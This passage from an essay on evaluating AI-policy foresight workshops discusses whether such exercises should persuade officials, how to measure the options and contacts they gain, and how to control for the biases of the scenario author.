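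Gardner, Barela and Bontoux's later guide is more open to experiments but still favours contribution analysis for foresight. The evaluator sets out how the project should lead to change, then tests whether the evidence supports a claim that it contributed. The guide also notes that many evaluations start after the project has begun, too late to collect baseline answers for comparison, and that evaluation budgets are often 10% of the project's cost or less. For a one-day workshop, that might pay for two surveys and some phone calls, which is another reason for pooling.

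The newest guidance, the Forum for Agricultural Research in Africa's *Criteria to Assess High-Quality Food Systems Foresight in Africa* (2026), sets out nine criteria for good foresight. It puts learning above accountability and says evaluators should never focus on predictive accuracy, because nobody can know the future. This is right for scenarios, which can be useful even if they never happen, but too strong for participants' beliefs. An official who leaves an AI exercise expecting a particular capability within a year has made a forecast that the organiser can check.

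One of the nine criteria is that foresight should change how people think and behave. Whether a change is good surely depends on its direction, and organisers disagree about whether they should choose that direction.

### Should an exercise persuade?

The case for persuasion is strongest when officials are wrong about something important. Many forecasters underestimated AI progress, and an official who still does may fail to prepare for systems that already exist. If the organiser has good evidence but leaves that official's beliefs alone, the error will affect policy. Hjort and colleagues used this kind of persuasion in a session that reported research results to Brazilian mayors.

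This case depends on the organiser being right. Officials can check claims about what AI systems can do today, so changing their minds about those claims is ordinary teaching. But after eight weeks of argument, well-informed people still disagreed by a factor of more than a hundred about the chance that AI causes human extinction. If an exercise raises officials' estimates from 5% to 20%, it has made them agree more with its organisers, but nobody can yet say whether it has improved their judgement. Officials also act for a public that did not choose the organiser. If officials suspect that a day presented as exploration was advocacy, they may distrust the next exercise, including the parts that are true.

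An exercise could instead aim to give participants more options and better contacts. An official who still puts the risk at 5% may leave with two workable responses she had not considered and the phone number of someone at an AI company. In an emergency, these could matter more than her probability estimate, but a survey of beliefs would record no effect. In their guide, Gardner, Barela and Bontoux suggest measuring both kinds of outcome, by asking whether foresight expanded the number of options an institution considered and by counting contacts from policymakers.

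However, more options are not always better, so someone also has to judge their quality. Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) did this in *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, a study of ten workshops where 54 participants used foresight methods to list the possible effects of an AI system. They compared teams with and without AI help on qualities such as how plausible and unusual the listed effects were. AI help improved the lists for a chatbot companion but made little difference for a system that allocates kidneys. At the six-month follow-up, an organiser could similarly give all three groups of officials a new incident and ask for possible responses. Judges who don't know who attended would then count the workable ones.

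Contacts are easier to count, but it is harder to show that the exercise produced them. The organiser could ask each official whom she would phone in an AI emergency, and then ask that person whether they know her. But officials can make contacts at any meeting where they have time to talk, while those who read a briefing alone will make none. To show that the role-play itself helped, the organiser would have to give the briefing group the same amount of time together.

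A sensible organiser could try to persuade officials about checkable facts and otherwise aim to help them find options and make contacts. She would have to state these aims beforehand, because once she has seen the results she can present a shift in beliefs as learning, or no shift as proof of her neutrality.

### Who writes the scenario

An exercise can persuade participants even when persuasion isn't its aim. Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos say that attitudes at the startup changed through "discovery rather than persuasion", because the developers themselves noticed that some legal requirements matched their own goals. The logging system gives this some support, since it did serve both. But the governance officer had helped to select the requirements and explained them to the group, and the survey afterwards asked for an example of a requirement that matched a quality goal but not for one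 that conflicted with it. The developers may have sincerely discovered a match that the organiser had arranged for them to find.

The facilitators of the Japanese workshop researched digital signs, and the first images they showed were of cities full of them. One participant asked, "So, are we supposed to imagine a future city in which signage ..." In an AI exercise, whoever writes the scenario decides how fast AI improves, whether companies hide accidents, and whether the first warning comes in time to act on. An official may argue freely about how to respond without questioning these assumptions.

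Publishing the author's own forecasts with the scenario would help officials allow for them. A better safeguard is to have two people who disagree about AI risk each write a scenario, and to randomise which one a workshop uses. Suppose officials then give the AI incident plan 12 more hours than officials on the waiting list do after the worried author's scenario, and 10 fewer after the sceptic's. The average effect is one hour, but officials are picking up the author's opinion from the exercise. If both scenarios add about 8 hours, the increase is less likely to depend on which of the two wrote the scenario, although spending a day on AI might still explain it.
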